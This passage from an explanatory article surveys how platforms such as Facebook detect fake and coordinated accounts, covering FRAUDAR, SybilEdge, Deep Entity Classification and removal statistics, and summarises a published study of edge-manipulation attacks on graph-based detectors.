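Facebook's existing defences had missed 76 per cent of the accounts caught for liking Pages, 89 per cent of those caught for following and 98 per cent of those caught at login. Cao and colleagues also ranked Facebook's accounts with SybilRank, the friendship-based method trialled at Tuenti. It put about 40 per cent of the accounts caught at login at the bottom, but only about 15 per cent of those caught for other actions. Some of the rest ranked in the middle or near the top, probably because they were hijacked accounts, which keep their owners' genuine friends.

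Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on the same object in a week without two of them matching too often, no matter how many accounts the seller owns. With their example settings of one-hour windows over a week, the limit is a 50-digit number, which is too large to be of practical use.

The deployment gives better, though ambiguous, evidence. Detections of bought likes and follows fell after the first month and then settled at around 100,000 accounts a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that sellers ran short of accounts or paused their campaigns. Some sellers may instead have learned to spread out their accounts' actions, which would also reduce detections but would still require more time or more IP addresses.

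### How FRAUDAR ignores camouflage

Both Facebook systems depend on timing, but FRAUDAR uses only the graph of who follows or reviews what. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed it for an attacker who knows the whole graph and the detector. The attacker's accounts can add any edges as camouflage, such as follows of celebrities.

FRAUDAR scores a set *S* of accounts and targets by its total weight divided by its size:

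$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}\right)$$

The first sum adds any prior suspicion $a_i$ about each node, such as evidence from the text of its reviews. The second covers every edge from an account $i$ to a target $j$ inside the set, and $d_j$ is the total number of edges the target receives from all accounts. An edge to a popular target counts for less, but the weight falls more slowly than $1/d_j$. If it fell as fast as $1/d_j$, a target with a single follower would contribute as much as one with thousands, and the search would pick out targets with one follower each.

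For example, four fake accounts might each follow the same three customers, who have no other followers. Each of the 12 follows weighs 1 / log 9, or 0.455, so the seven nodes score 12 × 0.455 / 7 = 0.78. If the operator then makes all four accounts follow the same 50 celebrities, who have a million followers each, the seven nodes still score 0.78, because the 12 follows among them and the customers' follower counts are unchanged. Adding a celebrity to the set would bring in four follows that weigh only 0.07 each. Their total of 0.29 is less than the average of 0.78 per node, so the search leaves the celebrities out.

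The result depends on weighting edges by the target's popularity rather than by the account's activity. If each follow weighed 1 / log(*k* + 5), where *k* is the number of users the account follows, the same camouflage would cut the score from 0.82 to 0.42. Genuine followers of the customers would also lower FRAUDAR's score, to 0.37 if each customer had 100 followers instead of four, but a seller cannot create genuine followers at will.

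FRAUDAR searches for the highest-scoring set by peeling, which removes the lightest node at each step. Hooi and colleagues prove that the result scores at least half as high as the best possible set. In the best set, every node's weight is at least the set's score, because removing a lighter node would raise the score. Just before peeling removes its first node from that set, the whole set is still present, so that node weighs at least the best set's score. Every other remaining node weighs at least as much, because peeling removes the lightest. Each edge counts towards the weight of two nodes, so the nodes' weights add up to at most twice the total used to calculate the score. The score at that moment is therefore at least half the best.

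### The limit on hidden fraud

The same guarantee limits how much fraud a graph can hide. If FRAUDAR's best set scores $\hat g$, no other set can score more than $2\hat g$. Suppose a seller uses $m$ accounts to serve $n$ customers, and at least a share $\lambda$ of each customer's edges come from the seller. A customer then has at most $m/\lambda$ edges in all, which puts a floor under the weight of each one. The number of fraudulent edges is therefore at most

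$$2\,(m+n)\,\hat g\,\log\left(\frac{m}{\lambda}+5\right).$$

On a graph of 90,000 Tripadvisor reviews, with $\lambda$ set to a half, the limit for 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 products was less than 2 per cent of the possible reviews between them. At 2 per cent, each product would get one fake review on average, which is hardly worth selling. The limit was looser on graphs from Epinions, Wikipedia and Amazon, because it depends mainly on how dense the densest genuine groups are. Fake accounts are therefore harder to hide where ordinary users rarely form tight groups.

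FRAUDAR may not find every account involved in a fraudulent block, although Hooi and colleagues say that it will catch any block above the limit "without fail". According to the longer journal version, *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (2017), FRAUDAR is certain to return at least one fraudulent node if the densest fraudulent group scores more than twice as high as the densest genuine one. Returning exactly the fraudulent nodes requires stricter conditions. The search also returns only one block, so a platform would have to remove it and run the search again to find a second seller.

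The assumption about $\lambda$ suits small customers better than famous ones. If a celebrity with a million genuine followers buys 10,000 more, the seller supplies only about one in a hundred of the followers. For 50 fake accounts, the limit is about a third higher if $\lambda$ is a tenth instead of a half, and about 83 per cent higher if it is a hundredth. The guarantee weakens slowly as $\lambda$ falls, but sales to popular customers are harder to rule out.

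### Planted fraud and the Twitter graph

Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts and 200 products in a sample of Amazon reviews with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They tested fake accounts with no camouflage, with random camouflage and with camouflage aimed at popular products, as well as hijacked accounts with genuine histories. Their score combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fakes flagged, and a perfect score is 1. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 in all four cases once the fakes had written at least 4 per cent of the possible reviews of the planted products. SpokEn, an earlier detector, reached its best score of 0.9 only without camouflage and when that share was above 6 per cent.

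Detecting the fakes was easier in this test than it would be on a real platform. At 4 per cent density, they wrote about 1,600 reviews in the block, compared with roughly 2,400 in the whole genuine sample. Camouflage aimed at popular products made sparse attacks easier to catch, because the extra reviews were concentrated on a few products, which formed a denser set together with the fakes.

The larger test used a Twitter graph from July 2009 with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, in which 68 per cent of all possible follows existed. The average follower followed about 2,900 of the 4,313 accounts.

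Hooi and colleagues checked 125 followers and 125 followed accounts from the block by hand, mixed with accounts from outside it so that the checkers did not know which were which. They judged 57 per cent of the followers and 40 per cent of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of outside accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12 per cent of random accounts. Tweets promoting two follower-selling services appeared on 41 per cent of the followers' accounts and 26 per cent of the followed accounts, but on very few outside the block. This is strong evidence that the block was organised, but weaker evidence about individual accounts, many of which showed no sign of fraud and could have belonged to real people who traded follows.

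### Small campaigns and real people

A seller who delivers slowly can stay under CopyCatch's weekly limit but gains nothing against FRAUDAR, which ignores time and counts all the follows together. A seller who serves few customers or uses many accounts can keep the links between accounts and customers sparse enough to escape FRAUDAR, but if those accounts deliver quickly, a time-based search may still find them. A platform that runs both kinds of detector forces sellers to use more accounts and deliver more slowly. Small campaigns may still escape both, since they can be smaller than SynchroTrap's minimum group size and stay within FRAUDAR's limit.

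Hijacked accounts do not weaken FRAUDAR's score, because it ignores their owners' genuine follows. But they give a seller more accounts to use, so someone who controls many infected browsers needs only a few likes from each. They also make enforcement harder, because the platform can't simply delete them. SynchroTrap therefore cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group.

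Sellers can also use willing people. *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, by Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, lists collusion networks, whose members promote one another, alongside fake and hijacked accounts. These people use their own devices at their own hours, which removes much of the timing and address evidence. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports only small differences between coordinated and ordinary accounts in some political campaigns, and notes that detection is especially hard when campaigns employ real people.

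### Newer detectors of coordinated accounts

A slow search for dense groups can prevent less fraud, because a customer may already have profited by the time it ends. Dupin, a system by Jiang and colleagues, speeds up peeling by removing many nodes at once on parallel processors. With FRAUDAR's weights, it searched a Twitter graph of 1.47 billion edges in about four seconds, while a leading parallel alternative took 72. The block it found was about 13 per cent less dense, so the faster search was somewhat less accurate. On billion-edge graphs, Dupin could have stopped up to 94.5 per cent of fraudulent transactions, compared with 45 per cent for slower parallel methods.

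Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) extend FRAUDAR's idea that popular targets are weak evidence. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, they also allow for how active each account is. They compare the posts, hashtags and links that two accounts shared with what chance would produce given the accounts' activity and the items' popularity. In a Cuban operation on Twitter, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce such a match less than one time in 100 for the less active pair, but more than nine times in ten for the more active pair.

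Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that the platform had identified. On average, their best version ranked a randomly chosen account from the operation above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 75 per cent of the time. The figure was close to 100 per cent for a Venezuelan operation but only 34 per cent for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The method can rank only accounts with a minimum level of activity, which excluded about half of the operations' 9,800 accounts.

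Many operators still don't bother to hide. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, searched posts on X, formerly Twitter, between May 2024 and March 2026 for Chinese-language accounts that kept repeating the same wording as other accounts. They found 734,173 such accounts, with about 495 million posts, without needing synchronised timing to identify them. X had suspended 97 per cent of these accounts, compared with 22 per cent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. X does not publish its reasons, so the suspensions support the method but do not prove each case.

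A search for exact copies would have failed because of simple disguises. The most common message appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before Ichikawa and colleagues removed emoji, links, spaces and similar variations.

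## Facebook's deployed classifiers of fake accounts

SynchroTrap and FRAUDAR can only find accounts that act as a group. Facebook also scores accounts individually, using classifiers trained on accounts it already knows to be real or fake. Two of these classifiers, SybilEdge and Deep Entity Classification, use information about the people and things linked to an account.

### How SybilEdge judges a new account

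The friendship-based defences started from a few known accounts. By 2020 Facebook had reliable labels for most of its active users, so it could study how each person treats genuine and fake accounts. *Friend or Faux* describes SybilEdge, which uses these patterns to classify accounts that are less than seven days old or have sent fewer than 50 friend requests.

People differ in whom they attract. Allowing for how many requests each kind of sender makes, 65 per cent of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to hear from one kind as from the other. They also differ in how well they spot fakes. Over a third were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind of sender as the other. SybilEdge combines the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

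$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\prod_{j}\,\frac{r_j^S}{r_j^B}\cdot\frac{A_j^S}{A_j^B}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the new account is fake, and $\pi$ is the share of fakes among new accounts. The product runs over every person $j$ who received a request from the account. $r_j^S$ and $r_j^B$ are the probabilities that a fake and a genuine sender, respectively, would choose person $j$. $A_j^S$ and $A_j^B$ are the probabilities that person $j$ would respond as they did to a fake and a genuine sender, respectively.

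Suppose 5 per cent of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a given one is fake are 1 to 19. A new account sends a request to someone whom fakes choose twice as often as genuine users do, and who accepts 90 per cent of genuine requests but only 30 per cent of fake ones. A refusal is seven times as likely if the sender is fake (70 per cent against 10). The choice of target and the refusal together multiply the odds by 14, which raises the probability that the account is fake from 5 to 42 per cent. A second refusal from a similar person raises it to 91 per cent. If the first person had accepted instead, the probability would have fallen to about 3 per cent.

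A user who accepts every friend request does so whether the sender is real or fake, so their acceptance doesn't change the odds that the sender is fake. In SybilRank, by contrast, such a user passes trust to every fake account they befriend.

Facebook has to estimate these rates from past requests, and many people have received few. SybilEdge therefore adds a fixed number of imaginary requests from each kind of sender and assumes that the person accepted them at their overall acceptance rate. For example, someone who refused both requests from fake accounts and accepted 8 of 10 from genuine users has raw acceptance rates of 0 and 80 per cent. With those rates, a single acceptance by this person would prove a sender genuine. Adding ten imaginary requests of each kind changes the rates to 56 and 73 per cent, so the person's answer is only weak evidence about the sender. If the person had received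 a hundred times as many real requests and answered them in the same proportions, the adjusted rates would be 3 and 80 per cent.

### What the sender cannot control

*Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) explains why evidence from friend requests is hard to manipulate. Operators choose whom their fake accounts approach, but the recipients decide whether to accept. An acceptance helps a fake account pass as real only if it comes from someone who usually rejects fakes.

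The three researchers also tested a version that uses only the answers. They trained both versions on three months of friend requests from the whole of Facebook and applied them to everyone who joined in the following week. They scored each version by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine account. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, the full version scored 0.91 and the answers-only version 0.80. Relying only on the answers, which the fakes' operator doesn't control, is therefore considerably less accurate. Facebook can reduce the weight of the choice of targets with a parameter, but SybilEdge then more often misses fakes that approach people who accept everyone and are popular with other fakes.

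On a national network of about a million users, SybilEdge scored above 0.91 for accounts with more than ten requests. The best of three competing methods, a belief-propagation method called SybilBelief, scored 0.77 at most and did no better than chance on accounts with more than 45 requests. Many of the busiest fake accounts had befriended people who accept anyone, and the competing methods counted those friendships as evidence that the accounts were genuine. The share of an account's requests that were refused had separated fake from genuine users well on Renren, but it generally scored below 0.7 on Facebook, where many fake accounts were seldom or never refused.

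The labels for these tests came from Facebook's other classifiers, which were applied once the accounts were older. Fakes that those classifiers missed counted as genuine in training and testing. The scores therefore show how early SybilEdge can make classifications that Facebook would otherwise make weeks later, but are little evidence of how well it detects fakes that escape every system. Randomly reversing 30 per cent of the training labels still left a score above 0.80 for accounts with more than 20 requests, but random errors are easier to average out than the consistent errors of a classifier that one operator has learned to fool.

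Some of the apparent mistakes were real people who had sent many unwanted friend requests. The researchers considered these detections useful, though a platform that closes fake accounts would have to treat such people differently. They say SybilEdge updates an account's score in real time after each request and answer, but they tested it on historical data and don't report a count of accounts removed in live use.

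### Accounts too new to have friends

Most graph-based detectors work only after a fake account has made friends, by which time it may already have done harm. Breuer, Tingley and colleagues (2023) call this the early detection paradox in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks*. Among new fake accounts on Facebook that eventually befriended a genuine user, the median account sent 16 friend requests before a genuine user accepted one, or 29 counting those it received.

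PreAttacK classifies a new account from its friend requests, without needing to know whether they are accepted. It checks whether the people the account sends requests to have also received them from fake accounts, and whether the people who send it requests usually send them to fakes. On Facebook's global network, it reached an AUC of about 0.9 after an account had sent and received a total of 20 requests. It can therefore flag a typical fake before the account befriends a real user.

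PreAttacK gains speed by not using the answers to friend requests, but this loses the part of SybilEdge's evidence that operators cannot supply themselves. However, it ignores requests between new accounts, so an operator cannot improve a fake account's score by opening a large batch of accounts at once. It also ignores how many requests someone sends, so it does not penalize genuine newcomers who add many friends in their first days.

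### Describing an account by its neighbours' neighbours

Deep Entity Classification, or DEC, handles accounts that have already passed Facebook's checks at sign-up and login. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) build it on a graph that includes groups, photos, posts, devices and IP addresses as well as people. They distinguish an account's direct features, such as its age or number of friend requests, from its deep features, which summarise the things linked to it. Deep features include the average age of an account's friends and the number of accounts that signed up from the same IP address.

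DEC usually goes two steps out in the graph, to nodes such as friends of friends and other members of an account's groups. It uses at most 50 neighbours per feature, chosen at random if there are more. For numerical data, it computes the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and quartiles. For categories such as home country, it computes the share of the most common value and the number of distinct values. This gives more than 20,000 features per account. A GNN learns how to combine features from neighbours, whereas DEC uses fixed statistics and applies machine learning only in a later step.

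An operator can choose how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its friends send. Each further step out in the graph adds more people whose behaviour the operator would have to change. Using several statistics also limits how well the operator can disguise a fake by adding genuine friends, a tactic that works well against a plain average. Suppose a fake has 30 friends, all fakes that are ten days old. If ten genuine users with accounts 2,000 days old accept its requests, the average age of its friends' accounts rises from 10 to 508 days, but the 25th percentile stays at ten days until the fake has more than 90 genuine friends. Collecting that many would also produce many refused requests, which Facebook's other systems look for.

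Xu and colleagues considered an operator who links many fake accounts together to control all their neighbours' features. If the group has no ties to anyone else, its isolation is suspicious. If it has a reasonable number of ties, almost all of its two-step features include data from real people. The operator also doesn't know what the features of a comparable group of genuine users look like.

DEC does not use an account's direct features. In an early spam model, whether a user had posted a link outweighed every other feature, so the model flagged nearly everyone who posted links. Spammers could have avoided detection by putting the address in an image.

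### Cheap labels first, human labels second

Human reviewers judge accounts accurately but slowly, because they look at hundreds of signals for each one. Xu and colleagues had 240,000 human labels, half for abusive accounts and half for genuine ones, which is too few to train a large model on 20,000 features. They also had a much larger set of approximate labels. User reports, automatic rules and recognisable traces of past attacks marked about 32 million accounts as abusive. Another 260 million active accounts, picked at random from those that nobody had flagged, served as examples of genuine users.

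In the first stage, a neural network learns from the approximate labels to recognise fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts. One network handles all four kinds, so what it learns about a common kind also helps it recognise a rare one. Its last hidden layer reduces each account's 20,000 features to 32 numbers. In the second stage, seven decision trees trained on the human labels turn those 32 numbers into a final score.

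Reviewers checked a sample of the approximate labels and found that 90 to 95 per cent were right. The accounts presumed genuine must also include some abusive ones. If 3.8 per cent of them were abusive, the average share that reviewers found on Facebook during the study, the training data contained about 10 million abusive accounts labelled as genuine. Xu and colleagues estimate that an operator who wanted to add to these deliberately would need thousands of accounts for some to be sampled, and tens of thousands to affect the human-labelled stage.

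### What DEC caught

Xu and colleagues compared three models on 30,000 abusive and 30,000 genuine accounts that had passed Facebook's early checks. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive accounts that the model flags.

| Model | Ranking score | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct features only | 0.81 | never reached 95% precision |
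| Deep features, one training stage | 0.89 | 22% |
| Deep features, two training stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The second stage barely changed the ranking score but more than doubled recall at 95 per cent precision, the level that matters to a platform. Precision would be lower on real accounts, however, if Xu and colleagues calculated it on this sample, in which half the accounts are abusive, as they appear to have done. Catching half of the sample's 30,000 abusive accounts at 95 per cent precision means flagging about 790 of its 30,000 genuine ones. Among a million active accounts of which 5.2 per cent are abusive, the same threshold would catch 26,000 abusive accounts and flag about 25,000 genuine ones, so nearly half the flags would be wrong.

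DEC's precision in live use never fell below 97 per cent over a month of human checks, so Facebook presumably set a much stricter threshold. This lowered recall. Reviewers labelled 20,000 random accounts a day during that month and found that 3.8 per cent were still abusive. Without DEC's removals the figure would have been 5.2 per cent, so DEC had caught about 27 per cent of the abusive accounts that other systems had missed. On a random sample of all accounts, including those that other systems had already caught, recall at 95 per cent precision was 98 per cent. Most abusive accounts are easy to detect, and the rest are hard even for DEC.

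The 27 per cent reduction is an estimate relative to what would have happened without DEC. It assumes that no other system would have caught the same accounts later and that operators would have opened the same number of new ones. VentureBeat (2019) had earlier reported a 20 per cent reduction over DEC's first two years. By the time Xu and colleagues published, DEC had run for more than two years and removed hundreds of millions of accounts.

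Extracting features from so many neighbours takes a lot of computation. DEC used 0.7 per cent of Facebook's total processing power, even with caching and the limit on neighbours. Total use still fell, because the accounts it removed had been using more than that. Human reviewers' work on abusive accounts fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Xu and colleagues were also testing GNNs, which looked more accurate but needed much more computation to train.

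### Attackers who learn from each ban

Before DEC, Facebook had seen operators adapt to a new detector within hours. Xu and colleagues had no reports of this after DEC's deployment, and neither precision nor recall declined during the month they measured. This supports their argument that deep features are hard to manipulate, but a month is a short time to observe an operator who needs to rebuild a network of accounts.

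They describe a cycle in which an operator finds a method that works, Facebook blocks it, and the operator tries variations until one succeeds or the cost becomes too high. This cycle makes detectors hard to test. If Facebook tries a new detector on a small share of accounts, operators lose little and have no reason to change, so the trial looks successful but performance drops after the full launch. Facebook sometimes leaves a random group of flagged accounts open to check whether they go on to commit abuse. It does not do this for every kind of abuse, because the accounts can harm people in the meantime.

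Labels also arrive after the attacks they describe. SybilEdge learns from accounts that are more than 30 days old, so a new way of choosing targets can be missing from its training data for weeks. For DEC, human labels took so long to collect that updating the model continuously would have brought little benefit over regular retraining. More than half of DEC's approximate labels for abusive accounts come from rules, which engineers usually write after they have seen the abuse.

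### Genuine accounts that Facebook closes

On a network of two billion users, the 1.4 per cent that DEC caught would be 28 million accounts. Even at 97 per cent precision, about 840,000 would be genuine. Flagged users can therefore complete a challenge to show that they are genuine, or ask for a human review. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) examines how Facebook can test changes to such challenges. Facebook adds reviewers' decisions on appeals to DEC's training data, so the system can learn from its mistakes, but only from those that users appeal.

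Operators often give their fake accounts a young age, so a classifier that used age could wrongly flag more young people. To avoid this kind of bias, Xu and colleagues removed age, gender and country from the account's own features, and found no significant differences in performance between groups. Facebook also monitors certain groups for sudden rises in false positives.

An attacker could try to get someone else banned by connecting them to a cluster of fake accounts. DEC ignores friend requests that the victim has not accepted, and one friendship with a fake account is not enough to cause a ban, so the victim would have to accept several requests.

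Wrongful closures were still a problem in 2026. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the company's AI moderation was closing Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that AI often decided users' appeals as well. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of enforcement at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram in the first half of the year. These figures cover enforcement in general, so the error rate for supposed fakes could be higher or lower.

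### Why removal counts do not measure missed abuse

The number of fake accounts a platform removes depends on how many operators create as well as on what share of them the platform catches. If operators create a billion fakes in one quarter and the platform removes 99 per cent of them, it reports 990 million removals and 10 million fakes survive. If operators create half as many in the next quarter and the platform catches only 95 per cent, removals fall to 475 million, which looks like an improvement, but 25 million fakes survive.

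Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems had found 99.9 per cent of them before any user reported them. The percentage covers only the accounts that Meta acted on, so a platform could miss most of its fakes and still report 99.9 per cent.

Prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake, comes closer to measuring what detectors miss. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up 4 per cent of Facebook's worldwide daily active users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 per cent in the fourth.

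| Quarter | Fake or abusive accounts removed | Estimated share of active users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2019 | 2.2 billion | about 5% of monthly users (2019) | *Friend or Faux* |
| Q4 2020 | 1.3 billion | 5% of monthly users | Xu and colleagues |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users | Meta |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users | Meta |

Removals in the last quarter of 2025 were half those in early 2019, yet the estimated share of fakes was about the same. Between the two 2025 quarters, both figures rose. The longer comparison is rough because the share's base changed from monthly to daily users, but the table shows no link between more removals and fewer surviving fakes. The share stayed at about 5 per cent, but DEC's estimate suggests that it would be higher without the detectors.

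Prevalence depends on people recognising the fakes in a random sample, and the best-disguised ones may pass as genuine. It also depends on which accounts are counted. The fake-accounts page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes personal profiles that people set up for a business or a pet, which may be harmless, and leaves out the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks each day.

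TikTok removed 86.3 million fake accounts worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (Associated Press of Pakistan, 2026), compared with 76.9 million in the second quarter of 2025 (The Himalayan Times, 2025). Between April and June 2026, TikTok's separate American business removed 14.6 million fake accounts and 781.4 million fake followers, and blocked 64.8 million spam accounts at sign-up, according to *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026). These numbers were well above the previous quarter's, and Hutchinson notes that the increase could mean either more spam or better detection.

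A total of removed accounts also gives every account the same weight. In the three months to December 2026, Meta (2026) removed more than 1.8 million accounts that it suspected of sextortion, which is threatening to release a victim's intimate images. In a quarter with 1.1 billion removals, that many accounts would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

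## Choosing which edges to change on a Twitter graph of 21 million users

SybilEdge and DEC rely on records that only Facebook holds, so an outsider would struggle to work out how to fool them. Score propagation needs only a graph and a few labelled accounts, and anyone who has collected part of the graph can simulate it. Wang and Gong used such simulations to look for the edge changes that would hide a chosen group of fake accounts with the least effort. They ran them on four graphs, the largest with 21 million Twitter users.

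### The detector

The detector they attacked, linearised belief propagation, computes an account's score from a starting value and its friends' scores:

$$p_u = q_u + w \sum_{v \in N(u)} p_v$$

Here $p_u$ is the score of account $u$ and $N(u)$ is the set of its friends. The starting value $q_u$, called the prior, is a positive number $\theta$ for known fakes, $-\theta$ for known genuine accounts and 0 for all other accounts. The weight $w$ is the same for every friendship. The detector applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle, then classifies accounts with negative scores as genuine.

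The formula simplifies an older method. *SybilBelief* (2013) describes a Sybil detector based on ordinary belief propagation, which keeps a separate message for each direction of every friendship and multiplies the messages that reach an account. This takes a lot of memory, and the scores may never settle if the graph contains loops. In *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) replaced the messages with a sum in a detector called SybilSCAR. They expressed each account's probability of being fake as its distance from 0.5. When these distances are small, adding them gives nearly the same result as multiplying the evidence. SybilSCAR was about ten times faster than their improved version of SybilBelief, and it can learn from known fakes and known genuine accounts together, whereas SybilRank starts only from genuine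 ones.

A single weight for all friendships treats them as equally good evidence. In *Semi-Supervised Node Classification on Graphs*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2020) attribute the method's lower accuracy than GNNs to this, and report that a version with learned weights beats the GNNs they tested. A constant weight also makes the attack easier to calculate, because changing one edge does not alter the weight of any other. Wang and Gong give this as one of their reasons for choosing the detector.

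### The attack as a minimisation problem

For every pair of accounts $u$ and $v$, let $B_{uv}$ be 1 if the operator changes their connection, by adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one, and 0 otherwise. Let $C_{uv}$ be the cost of that change. The operator wants to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{u<v} B_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

while giving every chosen fake a negative score and changing at most $K$ edges at any one account.

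The attacker must decide whether to change the edge between each of about 227 trillion pairs of accounts in the Twitter graph. These decisions can't be made independently, because each new edge changes the scores of the accounts at its ends, then of their friends, and so on through the graph. Wang and Gong first consider only pairs that include a chosen fake account. With 100 chosen fakes, this still leaves about 2 billion pairs, so they make three further approximations.

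They let each $B_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1, so a computer can adjust it gradually in whichever direction helps. At the end, they round values above 0.5 up to 1, keep at most $K$ changes per fake account and discard the rest.

They also drop the requirement that every chosen fake must pass. Instead, they minimise the total cost plus a penalty, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the chosen fakes' scores. With a larger $\lambda$, a given fall in score justifies a higher total cost.

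Finally, the method alternates between running one round of the detector on the current graph and adjusting the edges with the scores held fixed. Ten rounds were enough in the experiments.

The penalty term favors any drop in a fake account's score, even when the score is already negative, so the method can make unnecessary edge changes. With 100 fake accounts and up to 20 changes allowed for each, it could make at most 2,000 changes, and on Twitter it made between 1,855 and 1,997. The reported costs therefore probably overstate what a successful attack would require.

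### How prices change the best attack

Suppose a fake with a prior of 0 has two friends, both fakes with scores of +0.5, and the weight is 0.2. Its score is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = +0.2, so the detector flags it. The operator can add ties to genuine accounts with scores of −0.5 at a cost of 10 each, or drop ties between fakes at a cost of 1 each. If the friends' scores stay fixed, three plans succeed:

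| Plan | New score | Cost | Cost if every change costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add three genuine friends | 0.2 × (1.0 − 1.5) = −0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| Drop one fake friend, add two genuine ones | 0.2 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.1 | 21 | 3 |
| Drop both fake friends, add one genuine one | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 | 12 | 3 |

Dropping both fake friends without adding a genuine one gives a score of 0, which is not enough. All three plans take three changes, so an attacker who finds every change equally hard has no reason to prefer one. If genuine friends are harder to get, the easiest plan is to cut the ties between fakes. Operators who did this would end up with isolated fakes like those on Renren.

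In the full calculation, the friends' scores also change. If the fake keeps its fake friends and its own score falls from +0.2 to −0.1, each friend's score drops by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in the next round. Fakes that are friends with one another can therefore help each other pass.

### Graphs, targets and costs

Three of the graphs had only synthetic fakes. These graphs came from Facebook (4,039 users), Enron's email records (33,696 addresses) and the review site Epinions (75,877 members, linked by whom they trust). Wang and Gong copied each graph, labeled the copy fake, and joined it to the original with 10,000 random attack edges. The fakes therefore have the same network structure as the genuine users, so the detector cannot use that structure to tell them apart.

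The Twitter graph comes from the 2009 crawl that Hooi and colleagues also searched with FRAUDAR. It links only users who follow each other, because an operator of fake accounts can create one-way follows without the other user's cooperation. This leaves 265 million edges, including 18 million attack edges. The 145,183 accounts that Twitter had suspended count as fake, and 2.6 million active ones count as genuine. The detector was trained on 3,000 accounts of each kind on Twitter and 100 of each on the smaller graphs.

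In each test the attacker protected 100 fakes and could change up to 20 edges at each. Wang and Gong chose the fakes at random, as a connected group, or for being close to genuine accounts. They also tried three ways of setting costs:

- Every change costs 1.
- Each pair of accounts has a random cost between 1 and 10.
- A change costs 1 between two fakes, 10 between a fake and one of 100 genuine accounts that the operator has compromised, and 100 between a fake and any other genuine user.

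### How often the fakes passed

The table shows the share of protected fakes that the detector missed when they formed a connected group. Before the attack, the detector missed none on any graph.

| Graph | Random changes | Simple rule | Optimised, equal costs | Optimised, random costs | Optimised, costs of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Enron | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
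| Epinions | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Twitter | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The simple rule cuts a fake's ties to other fakes and uses any remaining changes to connect it to random genuine accounts. This rule got between 43 and 76 per cent of the fakes past the detector without any optimisation. Using optimisation to choose the genuine accounts raised this share further. The rates above 90 per cent all came from the graphs with synthetic fakes, and the highest rate on Twitter was 88 per cent.

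The attack was usually weakest on the Facebook graph, where users have 44 friends on average, compared with 11 on the Enron graph. It protected connected groups of fakes better than random fakes. On Facebook with equal costs, the detector missed 94 per cent of a connected group and 78 per cent of random fakes.

The attack also caused the detector to flag more genuine users. On Epinions the false positive rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent, or about 7,600 members, after at most 2,000 edge changes. On Facebook it rose from 1 per cent to between 9 and 11 per cent. A platform would probably notice so many new alerts and complaints, even if it did not know which fake accounts had caused them.

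### What the attacker needs to know

Wang and Gong repeated the attack with less information, guessing the detector's parameters and choosing their own training accounts. The value of $\theta$ made almost no difference, because doubling $\theta$ in the formula doubles every score without changing any account's sign. The weight mattered a little more. On Epinions, where the true weight was 0.01, the miss rate was still 0.88 when the attacker assumed 0.5. For an account with a prior of 0, the weight changes the size of the score but not its sign, as long as the friends' scores stay the same.

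The attack on Epinions also worked almost as well when the attacker knew only 20 per cent of the genuine accounts and the ties among them. But the attacker still knew every fake account, and half of the accounts were fake, so the attacker knew about 60 per cent of all accounts. On a real platform with many competing operators, each would know only its own fakes, and the experiment does not show how well the attack works with that little information.

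### Transfer to other detectors

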